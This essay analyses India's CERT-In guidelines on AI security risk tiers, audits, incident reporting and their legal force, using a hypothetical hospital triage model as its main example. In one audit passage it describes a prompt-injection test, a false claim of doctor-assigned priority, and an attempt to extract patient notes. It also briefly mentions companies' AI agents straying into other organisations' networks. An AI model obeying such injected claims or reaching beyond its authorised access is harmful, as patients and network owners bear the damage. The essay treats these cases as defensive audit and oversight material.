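| Report within six hours | 20 types of incident, including attacks on AI systems | All AI-related security incidents |
| Keep logs for 180 days | All computer and communications systems | Organisations that conduct AI security audits |
| Synchronise clocks | All computer and communications systems | All AI components |
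| Trace training data, configurations, prompts and changes | Not included | Included |
| Audit AI systems in nine domains | Not included | Included |
| Put every AI system in a risk tier | Not included | Included |

The reporting duty may have become wider. In the FAQs, CERT-In limited the six-hour deadline to more serious cases, such as severe attacks on public information infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale intrusions, and incidents that affect people's safety. Business Standard's report on the new guidelines says "all" AI-related security incidents. Taken literally, that could include every failed prompt injection, and a popular chatbot may get hundreds a day. CERT-In probably doesn't want that many reports.

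The guidelines may also cover incidents without an attacker. If a company's agent strays into another organisation's network, that organisation can report unauthorised access. The 2022 Directions may not have required the agent's owner to report anything, since nobody attacked the owner's AI system. The AI companies whose agents strayed before October disclosed this voluntarily, which fits this reading, although Indian law may not have applied to them anyway. An Indian company whose agent strays could now have six hours to tell CERT-In, if a stray agent counts as an "AI-related security incident".

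The main change for logs and clocks is that CERT-In now mentions AI explicitly. Previously, a company could have kept its firewall and database logs but deleted its chatbot's conversations, arguing that they were content, not logs. That would be harder to defend in an AI audit. The mention of AI isn't entirely new for agents, because CERT-In's May blueprint advised keeping audit logs for them and inventories of AI systems, according to Mondaq's *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint*.

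The 2022 Directions are also stricter than the reported guidelines in some respects. Organisations must keep their logs within Indian jurisdiction, though CERT-In said in the FAQs that they may store logs abroad if they can still produce them in a reasonable time. They must also name a point of contact for CERT-In. Data centres, cloud companies and VPN providers must keep their customers' details for at least five years. These requirements still apply even though the AI guidelines leave them out, and breaking the 2022 Directions can lead to penalties.

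A company that already follows the 2022 Directions should find the log and clock requirements fairly easy to meet. Traceability will probably take the most new work, especially where staff edit a chatbot's instructions in a text box that doesn't save earlier versions.

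## What is added for high-risk and critical systems

High-risk and critical systems get deeper, more frequent and more independent audits, along with heavier requirements for documentation, human oversight, monitoring, reporting and assurance. Business Standard gave no intervals or thresholds and didn't separate the duties for high-risk systems from those for critical ones, so it is unclear how much more a critical system needs.

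The newspaper's wording is confusing, but a system's tier has to be set before its audit. Otherwise a new system would have no tier, and an organisation could lower a system's tier by ordering a shallower audit.

Suppose a startup with 20 employees sells a triage model that ranks patients in hospital emergency departments by urgency. Twelve hospitals use it, and each sees about 150 emergency patients a day. The model reads the nurse's notes and measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, and a nurse can change the order it proposes. The startup built it on a language model that it rents from a large AI company. The triage model's tier would be at least high and probably critical, because a patient ranked too low could die.

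### How deep the audit goes

India's securities regulator, SEBI, sets the depth of an audit by the number of systems examined. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) told the firms that trade on it that a cyber audit must cover all their critical systems and a 25% sample of the rest. The auditor must report the sample size and the reasons for sampling. If auditors draw a new random sample each year, a given non-critical system has a 42% chance (0.75³) of being left out of three audits in a row.

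CERT-In can't copy this rule unchanged because it wants AI systems in every tier audited. The tier probably affects how rigorously auditors test each system.

For the startup's model, a light audit might use 100 past cases in which the patient turned out to be an emergency. Suppose the model puts one in every 500 real emergencies at the bottom of the queue. A test on 100 emergencies has only an 18% chance of catching at least one such mistake (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), but a test on 1,500 has a 95% chance. If a tenth of the patients at the twelve hospitals are real emergencies, the model makes this mistake about once every three days. Doctors have to confirm the right answer for each test case, so at two minutes a case, the larger test takes them 50 hours. That seems reasonable for a model that ranks emergency patients, but it would be excessive for a meeting summariser.

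The auditors should also attack the model. According to Mondaq, CERT-In's 2025 audit policy guidelines list red team assessments, in which testers act as intruders, separately from AI system audits, but a deep AI audit would probably combine the two. For example, if patients type their symptoms into a tablet in the waiting room, a tester could falsely add that a doctor has already marked this patient as top priority, and see whether the model moves the patient ahead of others. The tester could also try to get the model to reveal another patient's notes.

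Some of the most useful tests don't involve an attacker. A thermometer might send its reading in Fahrenheit when the model expects Celsius, or a blood pressure reading might be missing. The model should alert the nurse in either case. An auditor can check that it does, and that it doesn't silently rank patients with missing readings last.

### How often auditors return

In its 2025 guidelines, CERT-In already expects every organisation to arrange a comprehensive audit at least once a year, so the high-risk and critical tiers presumably add to that.

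More frequent audits alone wouldn't help the startup much. If it updates its model every month, yearly audits cover one version in twelve, and half-yearly audits cover two. Hospitals use the other versions on patients without an outside check. Testing the model before its first use in a hospital and again before every update would be better.

These extra tests could be cheap. Once doctors have confirmed the answers to the 1,500 cases, the startup can run them overnight on each new version. It would need to call the auditor back only if the results got worse or the model was put to a new use, such as ranking children. The auditor should keep a few hundred of the cases secret, because engineers who can see every case will eventually tune the model to them.

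A change of tier can also leave a gap between audits. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank patients from January to October, then uses it only to write discharge letters. The model's tier drops a month before the next audit. If the auditor looks only at the current use, nobody will examine the ten months in which the model ranked patients. Under the securities rules, NSE addresses a similar gap by requiring the next audit to include any period left unaudited when a firm changes category at the start of a financial year.

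In some sectors, another body is responsible for ensuring that cyber security audits take place. In the power sector, that body is CSIRT-Power, which works as an extended arm of CERT-In, according to the Press Information Bureau. A company that runs an AI agent in a power network may therefore have to answer to CSIRT-Power if it skips an audit.

### Who may do the audit

The engineers who built a model are the least independent people to audit it. An internal audit department is more independent, and an outside firm is more independent still, especially if it is an empanelled auditor and follows CERT-In's rules on fees and conflicts of interest. CERT-In could require different kinds of auditor for different tiers. It counts third-party assurance as part of effective assurance, so an internal audit alone probably wouldn't be enough for a critical system.

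A 20-person startup can't really audit itself at any tier that requires independence, because almost everyone there has worked on the model or reports to someone who has. A hospital chain with 8,000 employees could have an audit department whose staff have never met the developers. So if CERT-In allows internal audits for high-risk systems, the chain could use its own auditors, but the startup would still have to pay an outside firm.

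A firm on CERT-In's list may be excellent at auditing bank networks but have nobody who has ever tested an AI model. Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*, a commentary on the 2025 guidelines, explains that CERT-In publishes a snapshot of its empanelled auditors' skills on its website. Auditees should use it to find a firm that fits their needs, and should verify the credentials of the people the firm assigns. The startup could ask each proposed tester which models they have tested and what they found.

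The 2025 guidelines also advise auditees to award contracts of two to three years for applications that are critical (a use of the word that predates the AI tiers) or have many users. In the second year, an auditor already knows how the startup's model works and can spend more time on difficult tests. A longer contract may make the auditor less eager to please, since it doesn't have to win the client again every year. However, the same tester could overlook the same flaw three years in a row, so the audit firm should change some of the people it sends.

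### Documentation

The startup's documentation should cover what the model is for, which hospitals and patients the training data came from, and how often the model fails for different groups. It should also record who decided that the failure rate was acceptable, and why. These details help an auditor decide what to test. For example, if the training data came only from adults, the auditor should first test how the model performs on children.

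A higher tier could also mean a more detailed audit report. In the securities audits, NSE requires auditors to mark every item in the terms of reference as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable, and to justify each "not applicable". Otherwise, an auditor could use that label to skip a difficult test. For example, the startup might argue that fairness tests don't apply because its model never receives a patient's income or religion. An auditor who had to justify this in writing might notice that the model receives the patient's name and home address, which reveal a good deal about both.

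### Outside suppliers

Narayanan and colleagues say organisations in India should investigate the third-party models, datasets and cloud services they use, and include audit rights in their contracts. This affects the startup both as a supplier to the hospitals and as a customer of the company whose language model it rents.

If all twelve hospitals used their audit rights separately, the startup would get twelve audits of the same model. One good audit with a report every hospital can read would be cheaper and probably better. Each hospital would still have to examine its own use of the model, including whether its measurements reach the model correctly and what its nurses do with the ranking.

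The startup has much less power over the AI company. A customer with 20 employees is unlikely to be allowed to send in auditors. It can more realistically ask for advance notice of changes, the right to stay on the same version for a few months, and the results of audits by others. If the AI company refuses all of these, the startup should consider another supplier or a smaller model it can run on its own servers. The smaller model might rank patients less accurately, so the startup would have to test whether the extra control is worth any loss of accuracy.

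### Who can stop the system

The required level of human oversight also depends on the tier. In an emergency department, the nurse at the desk should be able to move a patient up without asking anyone. The nurse in charge of the shift should be able to turn off the patient ranking, even at night when managers are unavailable. The startup needs a way to turn it off in all twelve hospitals at once, because it may learn about a flaw from one hospital before the others notice it.

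Turning the model off is safe only if the staff can manage without it. After two years of using it, some nurses may never have prioritized a full waiting room themselves. A hospital can test this by turning the model off on a quiet afternoon and timing how long the staff take to prioritize the patients. If they take 40 minutes, staff will not risk turning the model off on a busy night.

A power network that uses an AI agent needs automatic limits as well as an off switch, because the agent can make dozens of changes before an operator reaches the switch. For example, the network could block any changes beyond the first five in a minute until a person has looked at them.

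### Monitoring between audits

CERT-In considers continuous monitoring part of effective assurance, and its May blueprint has a chapter on security validation, assurance and continuous testing. The startup should monitor what happens to patients after the model ranks them, as well as its servers, because the model can be online and still rank patients badly.

Suppose each hospital has 60 patients a day whom the model ranks as non-urgent, and one in 200 of them normally ends up in intensive care within a day. That is about 9 patients per hospital in 30 days. If an update doubles the rate, each hospital will see about 18, which is unlikely to be chance. But this takes a month, and by then the faulty model has harmed people. If the startup combines the figures from all twelve hospitals, it gets the same amount of evidence in two and a half days.

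The hospitals therefore have to share patient outcomes with the startup quickly. They may hesitate for privacy reasons, but the startup needs only daily counts for this, not names or medical records.

It is less clear how reporting could depend on the tier, since the six-hour deadline for reporting incidents covers every AI system. Perhaps organisations have to report regularly on high-risk systems even when nothing has gone wrong, or inform their own boards as well as CERT-In.

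### Fixing what the auditors find

Under the 2025 guidelines, an organisation's management has to fix the auditors' findings and approve in writing any risk it accepts, according to Mondaq. Stricter limits on which risks management may accept would make sense for a critical AI system. For instance, the startup's founder shouldn't be able to accept a risk to patients on the hospitals' behalf unless the hospitals know about it.

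Fixing a model usually takes longer than fixing ordinary software. CERT-In's May blueprint sets patching targets of hours or days, but if the startup's model underrates chest pain in young women, collecting more cases and retraining it may take weeks. In the meantime, the startup can add a rule that sends every patient with chest pain straight to a nurse. This makes more work for the nurses, but the startup can do it the same afternoon.

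The follow-up audit should repeat the whole test, not just the cases that failed. Retraining changes the model's behaviour beyond those cases, so a version that handles chest pain better may have become worse at recognising strokes. After an ordinary software patch, by contrast, the auditor can often check just one function and a few things that depend on it.

### No exemption for small firms

A startup with a high-risk or critical system must meet the same requirements as a hospital chain with thousands of employees, because the rule against exemptions reported by Hindustan Times covers both tiers. Small firms may still get some relief in the low and moderate tiers.

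CERT-In's website offers a separate, simpler set of 15 basic cyber defence controls for micro, small and medium enterprises. Those controls cover a company's general security, and a small company often has less for an attacker to damage. Small size doesn't justify simpler rules for an AI system in a high tier, because the tier already reflects how much damage the system could do.

The main argument for equal treatment is that a patient who waits too long is harmed just as badly whether the developer has 20 employees or 20,000. A small software company can also affect many people. The startup's model ranks 1,800 patients a day, far more than any one of its hospitals could with its own model.

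An exemption would also be easy to exploit. A hospital chain that developed its own ranking model would face the full requirements, but it could avoid some of them by buying the model from an exempt startup, or even from a small subsidiary set up for the purpose. The companies with the fewest staff to look after the riskiest systems might then end up running them.

The argument against is mostly about cost. Suppose an audit takes 30 working days at 25,000 rupees a day, or 750,000 rupees in total. If average pay is 1.2 million rupees a year, the audit costs about 3% of payroll for the startup and 0.03% for a company with 2,000 employees. These prices are made up, but the difference would be similar with real ones, because the cost of testing a model depends on the model and hardly at all on the size of the company.

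Monitoring may cost more than the audit fee. If it requires someone to be at work at all hours, the startup needs at least 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week divided by 40), a fifth of its staff. An engineer on call at home would cost much less. A large company probably has a night shift already. If CERT-In wants to help small firms without lowering the standard, it could start by clarifying whether an engineer on call is enough.

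The startup can pass some of the cost on to its customers. Split among twelve hospitals, the audit fee is 62,500 rupees each, which a hospital could probably afford. But a new startup with only one hospital as a customer needs the same audit, and would have to charge that hospital twelve times as much or absorb the difference. The requirements are therefore hardest on new companies, including those with better models than the established ones.

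This is slightly at odds with the government's general AI policy, which puts innovation ahead of restraint (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2026). The same document reports that nearly 90% of Indian startups use AI in some form. Most probably use it for tasks such as writing code and answering emails, which would rarely be high-risk. The equal treatment that Hindustan Times reported would seriously burden a much smaller group, whose products make or influence important decisions.

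### Whether India has enough auditors

Even a startup with enough money may struggle to find an auditor. It is unclear how many of CERT-In's 231 empanelled auditors can test AI. If each firm completed one deep AI audit a month, they could do about 2,770 a year. If only a fifth had suitable staff, the number would fall to about 550. The firms also have ordinary audits to do, often for banks and power companies that have been clients for years and can pay more than a startup.

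NSE seems to have had similar concerns about ordinary cyber audits. It advises its members to check the size of an auditor's team and how many other members it already serves before appointing it. For example, if each tester works 240 days a year, a firm with 6 testers and 90 clients has 16 days of tester time a year for each client. The startup's 30-day audit would take almost twice that, so the firm would have to turn down other work or rush.

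The government is trying to train more people through CSPAI, a certification programme that teaches AI security skills to cyber security professionals. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, told the lower house of parliament about it in July, according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). The training should help with prompt injection and data poisoning, which are much the same in a bank and a hospital. But a certified tester still won't know whether a patient with a fever and a stiff neck should be seen before one with a broken leg, so the startup's auditor also needs doctors, and hospitals have few to spare.

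A shortage of auditors would also hurt patients if it delayed a model that ranks them better than the current method. That is a good reason to give small firms more time or help them pay, but a weak one for letting them test less. If the model is dangerous, a shorter audit makes it more likely that hospitals will find out only after it has harmed patients.

A group of hospitals could also build one set of test cases, have doctors confirm the answers once, and let auditors use them to test every company's ranking model. The 50 hours of doctors' time would then cover ten startups instead of one. Auditors would still have to attack each model separately and keep some of the cases secret. A hospital with unusual patients would also need extra cases of its own.

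## Whether the tiers are legally binding

The tiers probably don't bind anyone by themselves. Hindustan Times reported that CERT-In named no legal provision in the guidelines, gave no start date and set no consequence for ignoring them. It would be hard to prosecute a company merely for never classifying its AI systems. But CERT-In could change this with a short order, and some duties in the guidelines already bind companies for other reasons.

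### "Must" and "should"

Business Standard's report uses stricter language. Companies "must" classify every AI system, report incidents, keep logs and keep records traceable, but they "should" conduct audits across the nine domains. Taken literally, this would make the classification compulsory and the audit optional, although the main purpose of the tier is to shape the audit. The rule on logs applies to enterprises "conducting AI security audits", so a company could avoid it by not conducting one.

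These verbs are weak evidence because they come from the newspaper's paraphrase and may not be CERT-In's own. In the headline, CERT-In only "calls for" audits. Even a "must" from CERT-In wouldn't settle the matter, because a document can use "must" without being legally binding. Whether the tiers are binding depends on which powers CERT-In has and which of them it used.

### Guidelines and directions

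Section 70B of the IT Act, as reproduced in Lawgist's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team to serve as national agency*, sets a penalty for disobeying CERT-In's directions but none for ignoring its guidelines. Subsection (4) lists CERT-In's functions, which include issuing guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers on information security. Subsection (6) lets CERT-In call for information from, and give directions to, service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person". Under subsection (7), anyone who withholds the information or disobeys the direction faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one crore (10 million) rupees, or both.

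Parliament raised the maximum fine from one lakh (100,000) rupees to one crore, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Jan Vishwas Act Amends Provisions Of The IT Act* (2024). The change took effect on 30 November 2023, according to Trilegal's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023* (2023). Under the old maximum, the triage startup could have saved money by paying the fine instead of paying 750,000 rupees for its audit, if nobody went to prison. The new maximum is about 40% of the startup's yearly payroll, but only 0.4% of the payroll of a company with 2,000 employees on the same average pay.

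Parliament passed a second law of this kind in 2026. TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* lists the 79 Acts it amended, and the IT Act is not among them. The 2023 law also raises fines every three years by 10% of the minimum amount. The first increase would have come around the end of November 2026, but it seems not to apply to section 70B, which sets only a maximum fine.

### The argument that the tiers bind

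A lawyer could still argue that the tiers are legally binding. On this argument, CERT-In used its power under the IT Act when it told organisations to classify their AI systems, and an instruction under that power is a direction even if it is titled guidelines. Disobeying a direction is an offence, so an organisation that refused to classify its systems would commit one.

Whether CERT-In gave an instruction depends partly on the verbs in the guidelines and partly on how much CERT-In left organisations to decide. If the guidelines don't explain how to combine the tiering factors, a company that rates everything as low risk could say it has complied.

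CERT-In's power to issue the guidelines is hard to dispute. *Strengthening India’s Cyber Defence* (2025), by the law firm AZB & Partners, says that CERT-In issued its July 2025 audit guidelines "in discharge of its statutory authority", and connects them with its powers to call for information and give directions. It also points to rules from 2013 that require CERT-In to provide services related to security assurance and audits. The same reasoning would apply equally well to the November guidelines.

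But CERT-In's power to issue guidelines doesn't include the power to punish people who ignore them. The same clause also covers white papers, and ignoring a white paper isn't a crime. AZB & Partners didn't claim that ignoring the 2025 guidelines was an offence, and found that the consequences in that document were mainly for auditors, not auditees.

The weakest step in the argument is treating a guideline as a direction. But section 70B prescribes no form for a direction, and subsection (6) lets CERT-In give directions "for carrying out the provisions of sub-section (4)", which include issuing guidelines. A court might give more weight to what CERT-In told people to do than to the document's title.

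There are better reasons to distinguish guidelines from directions. Parliament used different words for them in different subsections and attached the penalty to only one. Courts usually read criminal provisions narrowly, since people should be able to tell in advance what they could go to prison for. CERT-In has also issued explicit directions before. It cited subsection (6) in the title of the 2022 Directions and gave organisations 60 days before they took effect. The November guidelines have no start date, so it would be difficult even to say on which day a company began to disobey them.

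The menu on CERT-In's *Advisories* page lists directions under section 70B separately from guidelines and the May blueprint. The list of duties in *The Information Technology Act 2000*, from the government's National e-Governance Division, similarly ties the penalty in section 70B(7) to withholding information from CERT-In or disobeying its directions.

Lawyers at Khaitan & Co wrote that the May blueprint was not binding and that no statutory provision for making rules with the force of law backed it. JSA likewise described CERT-In as encouraging organisations to have continuous audits. This doesn't really conflict with what AZB & Partners said about the 2025 guidelines, because CERT-In can have statutory authority to give advice without that advice being binding.

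Even if a court accepted the whole argument, subsection (8) would let it take up a prosecution only after a complaint by an officer CERT-In has authorised. A patient harmed by an unclassified triage model couldn't start a prosecution, and neither could a competitor who had paid for the audits.

CERT-In could make the tiers binding without Parliament by issuing a direction under subsection (6) that orders companies to classify their AI systems by a certain date. It would then need to define the tiers clearly enough for a criminal court to apply them, which may be one reason it chose guidelines instead.

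CERT-In could also use its power to call for information, for example by asking a company for a list of its AI systems and their tiers. Refusing to answer would be an offence even if failing to classify the systems isn't. A company that hasn't classified its systems could truthfully say so, but few would want to admit that to CERT-In in writing.

### Duties that bind anyway

Suppose the telephone company never put its chatbot in a tier, deleted its logs after two weeks and did not report the leak. Leaving the chatbot unclassified probably broke no law, but the company could still be prosecuted over the logs and the missing report, because the 2022 Directions cover both. Khaitan & Co considered the blueprint non-binding but described the six-hour reporting duty as mandatory for the incidents those directions cover. Synchronising clocks is also mandatory.

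Several duties rest on the guidelines alone, including classification, audits in the nine domains, traceable records of training data and prompts, and everything CERT-In adds for high-risk and critical systems. The guidelines do not exempt small firms, but this binds those firms only to the extent that the requirements themselves are binding. If the guidelines also widen the reporting duty, no penalty applies to breaches of the added part.

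The binding duties are the same in every tier, and a company can ignore the duties that depend on risk without committing an offence. A company short of money could meet the binding duties first and put off the risk-based ones indefinitely.

An audit may still be compulsory under other rules. AZB & Partners explain that companies regulated by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) or SEBI must already have cyber security audits by empanelled auditors. A bank therefore can't refuse an audit, though it might argue that nobody has ordered it to audit its lending model in the way the November guidelines describe.

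### How the tiers could gain force without a new law

The most direct way to make the tiers binding is through the auditors. CERT-In decides which firms are on its list of empanelled auditors, and under the 2025 guidelines it can put a firm on a watch-list, suspend it or remove it. If CERT-In treated the AI guidelines as part of the terms for staying on the list, an empanelled auditor would have to ask for a system's tier before starting work, even if the client objected. AZB & Partners also note that auditors must share their reports with CERT-In within five days of finishing an audit. CERT-In could then see which companies had not assigned tiers and which had put suspiciously many systems in the low tier. But this would affect only companies that hire an empanelled auditor.

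Sector regulators could make the tiers binding on the firms they supervise. The RBI can give banks binding instructions and fine them, so it could require every bank to classify its AI systems under CERT-In's guidelines and have the high-risk ones audited every year. The securities market already has a weaker link to CERT-In's guidance. In its circular on compulsory cyber audits, NSE points trading firms to CERT-In's 2025 guidelines as a reference. It doesn't order firms to follow them, but an auditor who has to follow the circular will probably read the guidelines too.

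The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India could adopt CERT-In's tiers in the final version of its guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems. It published the draft on 30 October, five days before CERT-In published its guidelines, according to *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026). If the regulator wrote its own scale instead, a telephone company might have to rate the same chatbot twice.

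Regulators would probably make the tiers compulsory in some sectors and not others. A tier could be compulsory for a bank's credit model but not for the same model used by a furniture shop that sells on instalments. The triage startup would also be unaffected unless a health regulator acted, even though its model is more dangerous than the credit model.

Public procurement could help there. A state government that wants a triage model for 40 public hospitals could accept bids only from companies with a recent audit. It could also set the tier in the tender. The startup then couldn't save money by rating its model as moderate, and all bidders would face the same audit. This works only for systems the government buys, and only if the officials who write the tender know enough to choose the right tier.

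Private customers can also make the tiers binding by contract, and some may have done so by accident. A supplier's promise to follow "applicable law" probably doesn't cover the tiers, but if it promised to follow "applicable law and government guidelines", a customer could argue that it broke the contract by not classifying its systems. The customer might then end the contract or claim damages without CERT-In's involvement. Contracts also need to specify who pays when several companies' products contribute to harm. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a discussion paper in October on how existing legal doctrines apply to AI agents with several vendors, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026).

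An insurer could ask about the tiers before it sells a company cyber insurance. A company that falsely says it has classified and audited all its systems risks having the insurer reject its claim after a leak. The insurer could also charge more for critical systems, but it would need to know that different companies mean the same thing by "critical". Companies that don't buy cyber insurance would feel no pressure from any of this.

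Finally, a court could use the guidelines to decide whether a company's security was reasonable. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) treats data security for AI as falling under both the IT Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The 2023 Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires "reasonable security safeguards" against breaches of personal data and allows fines of up to 250 crore rupees, 250 times the maximum for disobeying CERT-In. It doesn't specify which safeguards are reasonable for a chatbot, so whoever has to decide will look for a standard, and guidelines from the national cyber security agency are an obvious candidate.

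Lawyers have already suggested this about another CERT-In document, the April advisory on frontier AI. The Mondaq commentary on the advisory described preparedness for AI incidents as increasingly "a baseline compliance expectation" for judging an organisation's readiness. Khaitan & Co advised companies to treat the blueprint as a sign of what regulators will expect.

A customer who sued over a leak would still have to show that the missing tier contributed to it. At the telephone company, the engineer removed the login check only a day before the theft began, so even a half-yearly audit would probably have missed it. The customer would have a better case if the flaw had existed for two years and any competent tester would have found it.

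This use of the guidelines could also discourage honest ratings. If a company rates its chatbot as critical and then skips the audit, its opponents will use the rating in court as evidence that it knew about the danger. Rating the same chatbot as low would avoid creating that evidence, though an expert could challenge the rating. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a careless rating, or none at all, as worse than an honest rating with a late audit.

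Of these routes, I expect sector regulation to matter most, because regulators can set one rule for a whole industry and check compliance every year. Contracts may have an effect sooner, since a large customer can change its terms without consulting anyone.

### The government's AI regulation paper

A new AI law could make risk tiers binding, but the government hasn't yet published even a consultation paper on one. On 8 October 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised the paper within 30 days (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026), so it was due by 7 November. He said that safety was the most important point and that India needed a "techno-legal solution" because legislation alone could not govern AI (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026).

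On 23 October the minister went further and said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*. This changed the government's position from December 2025, when it told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and sector regulators were enough and that India didn't need a single AI law at that stage.

The ministry did not publish the consultation paper by the deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The newspaper noted that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption.

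It is therefore too early to tell whether the paper will use risk tiers. The minister's reported remarks covered safety, deepfakes, skills and human oversight, but not a classification of AI systems. Tiers would be consistent with the government's 2025 governance guidelines, which it described as risk-based. Outside government, *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) argues that India should borrow the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act and hold the state to the same standard as business.

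If the government chooses tiers, it will have to decide whether to use CERT-In's. CERT-In designed its tiers for security audits, and a general AI law would also have to cover harms such as biased lending. A separate legal scale could handle these harms better, but a bank might then have to classify the same model as high-risk under the law and moderate under CERT-In's guidelines, and document each rating separately.

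## How these tiers differ from other four-level scales

CERT-In's tiers share most of their names with other scales, so a rating is of little use to anyone who doesn't know what it describes. A telephone company might soon use "critical" for an AI system, a software flaw and an incident, with a different test for each.

### Flaws and systems

CERT-In's July 2025 audit guidelines already rated individual flaws on a four-level scale of low, medium, high and critical. CERT-In requires auditors to report two scores, one for how severe a flaw is and one for how likely attackers are to exploit it. These scores help an organisation decide which flaws to fix first, whereas a tier affects how hard auditors look for flaws.

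The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a score of 9.0 or more is critical, and 7.0 to 8.9 is high. For most flaws, the score is the sum of a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit (at most 3.9) and a number for the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (at most 5.9). If anyone on the internet can take over a server without a password, both numbers are at their maximum and the score is 9.8.

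The other score, from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers somewhere will exploit the flaw. If a company has one flaw with severity 9.8 and probability 0.01, and another with severity 7.5 and probability 0.9, it should probably fix the second first, because attackers are 90 times as likely to exploit it.

A low-risk system can have a critical flaw. The assistant that answers staff questions about holidays from the published handbook rates 1 on every tiering factor, but it might run on a web server with the 9.8 flaw. An attacker who took over that server could use it to reach other machines on the company's network, so the company should patch it as fast as any other server. The repair deadlines in CERT-In's May blueprint, which Mondaq summarised, depend on a flaw's severity and exposure, so a low tier does not justify a delay.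 The flaw would not normally change the tier. But if the auditors found a payroll password on the server, the company would have to reconsider the tier, because the assistant could reach more than anyone had assumed.

A critical system can also have no known flaws. Auditors could test the power agent for a month without finding one, and a bad change by the agent could still black out a city. The agent might make such a change because it misjudged a rare combination of a heatwave and a failed line, a kind of error CVSS wasn't designed to score. Passing an audit shouldn't lower the agent's tier, because the agent would then get a lighter audit next time for having passed a thorough one.

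The two scores also leave out things that matter for AI systems, such as the number of people affected. In the telephone company's leak, an attacker with no account could read other people's bills but not change them. That gives a CVSS score of 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5, which is high but not critical. The score would be the same whether the leak affected 60 customers or 30 million, although CVSS has optional adjustments for how much an organisation needs to keep its data confidential. CERT-In's tiering factors include the scale of the data, so the chatbot's tier could differ between the two cases.

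EPSS would not score this flaw, because it covers only flaws on a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The telephone company's own engineer introduced the flaw by removing a login check. Many flaws in AI systems also originate inside the company, since companies write their own prompts and decide what a model can reach. An auditor then has to estimate the likelihood of exploitation in some other way, which is easy here because somebody had already been exploiting the flaw for 19 days.

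### The EU's list of uses

The European Union's AI Act is a general law on AI, and people often draw it as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The top level is a ban, so it doesn't correspond to CERT-In's critical tier. When the Act was a draft, Business Standard listed social scoring, the manipulation of vulnerable groups, and real-time facial recognition among the practices it would prohibit. The final Act keeps versions of these bans, with some exceptions for the police.

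As far as the press has reported, CERT-In's guidelines don't ban any type of AI system. A company that used AI to score people on their social behaviour would have to put the system in a tier and have it audited, though other Indian laws could still forbid it.

Below the bans, a system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a toy, or because it is used in one of eight listed areas, which include critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Act places few requirements on most other systems. For a chatbot, it generally requires only that customers be told they are talking to a machine. The telephone company's chatbot could therefore be critical for CERT-In, because it can leak millions of records, but face hardly any requirements under the Act. The EU deals with such leaks mainly through its data protection law.

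A bank's credit-scoring model is high-risk under the Act because the list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. This is true regardless of the number of customers or whether a loan officer checks every decision. The model is also in CERT-In's high tier under the illustrative ratings used earlier.

If the bank used the credit model to score companies instead of people, the model would no longer fall under the credit-scoring entry on the EU's list. The list also exempts AI that detects financial fraud. But under CERT-In's factors, a fraud detector that could freeze a customer's account without human approval might well be in the same tier as the credit model or a higher one.

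The power agent is probably high-risk under the Act, but the electricity company could argue that it isn't. The Act's high-risk list covers AI that serves as a "safety component" in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The Act's definition of that term includes components whose failure endangers people or property, as a blackout could. But its introductory text describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. An agent that runs the network could fall outside that description.

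The credit model and the power agent may have the same level in the EU. CERT-In's scheme could separate them, since the worst-factor rule makes the agent critical and the credit model high, but the averaging rule makes both high.

The Act's high-risk duties haven't started. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bans have applied since February 2025.

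The two schemes also put the work on different companies. Under the Act, most of the high-risk duties fall on the company that develops the system, which must meet them before selling it. CERT-In asks organisations that use AI, as well as those that develop it, to assign a tier. If an Indian software company sold the same credit model to banks in Paris and Mumbai, the company would have to prepare the EU documents for the Paris sale, while the Mumbai bank would have to assign the model a tier and arrange the audit.

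### India's governance guidelines and the telecom draft

India's own AI policy, the India AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025, takes a "risk-based, evidence-led and proportional" approach and does not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The risks the bureau mentions include bias, discrimination, exclusion and a lack of transparency.

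These are kinds of harm, so a company can't use them as a scale. They help ministries and regulators decide where India needs safeguards, but a bank can't use them to rate its lending model as moderate or high risk. They also cover much more than security, including harm from a model that rejects too many women even though nobody has attacked it.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) has proposed risk levels that apply the general policy to the telecom industry. Its draft guidelines of 30 October aim to ensure that the industry applies the governance guidelines consistently, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) explains that each company would need a board-approved AI policy that classifies systems as high,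 medium or low risk. The company would consider a system's importance to the network and its services, its financial and operational effects, and its possible effects on consumers.

This scale has three levels, so "high" is the top one, while in CERT-In's scheme it is the second-highest. A manager who copied "high" from one form to the other could put a critical system in too low a tier.

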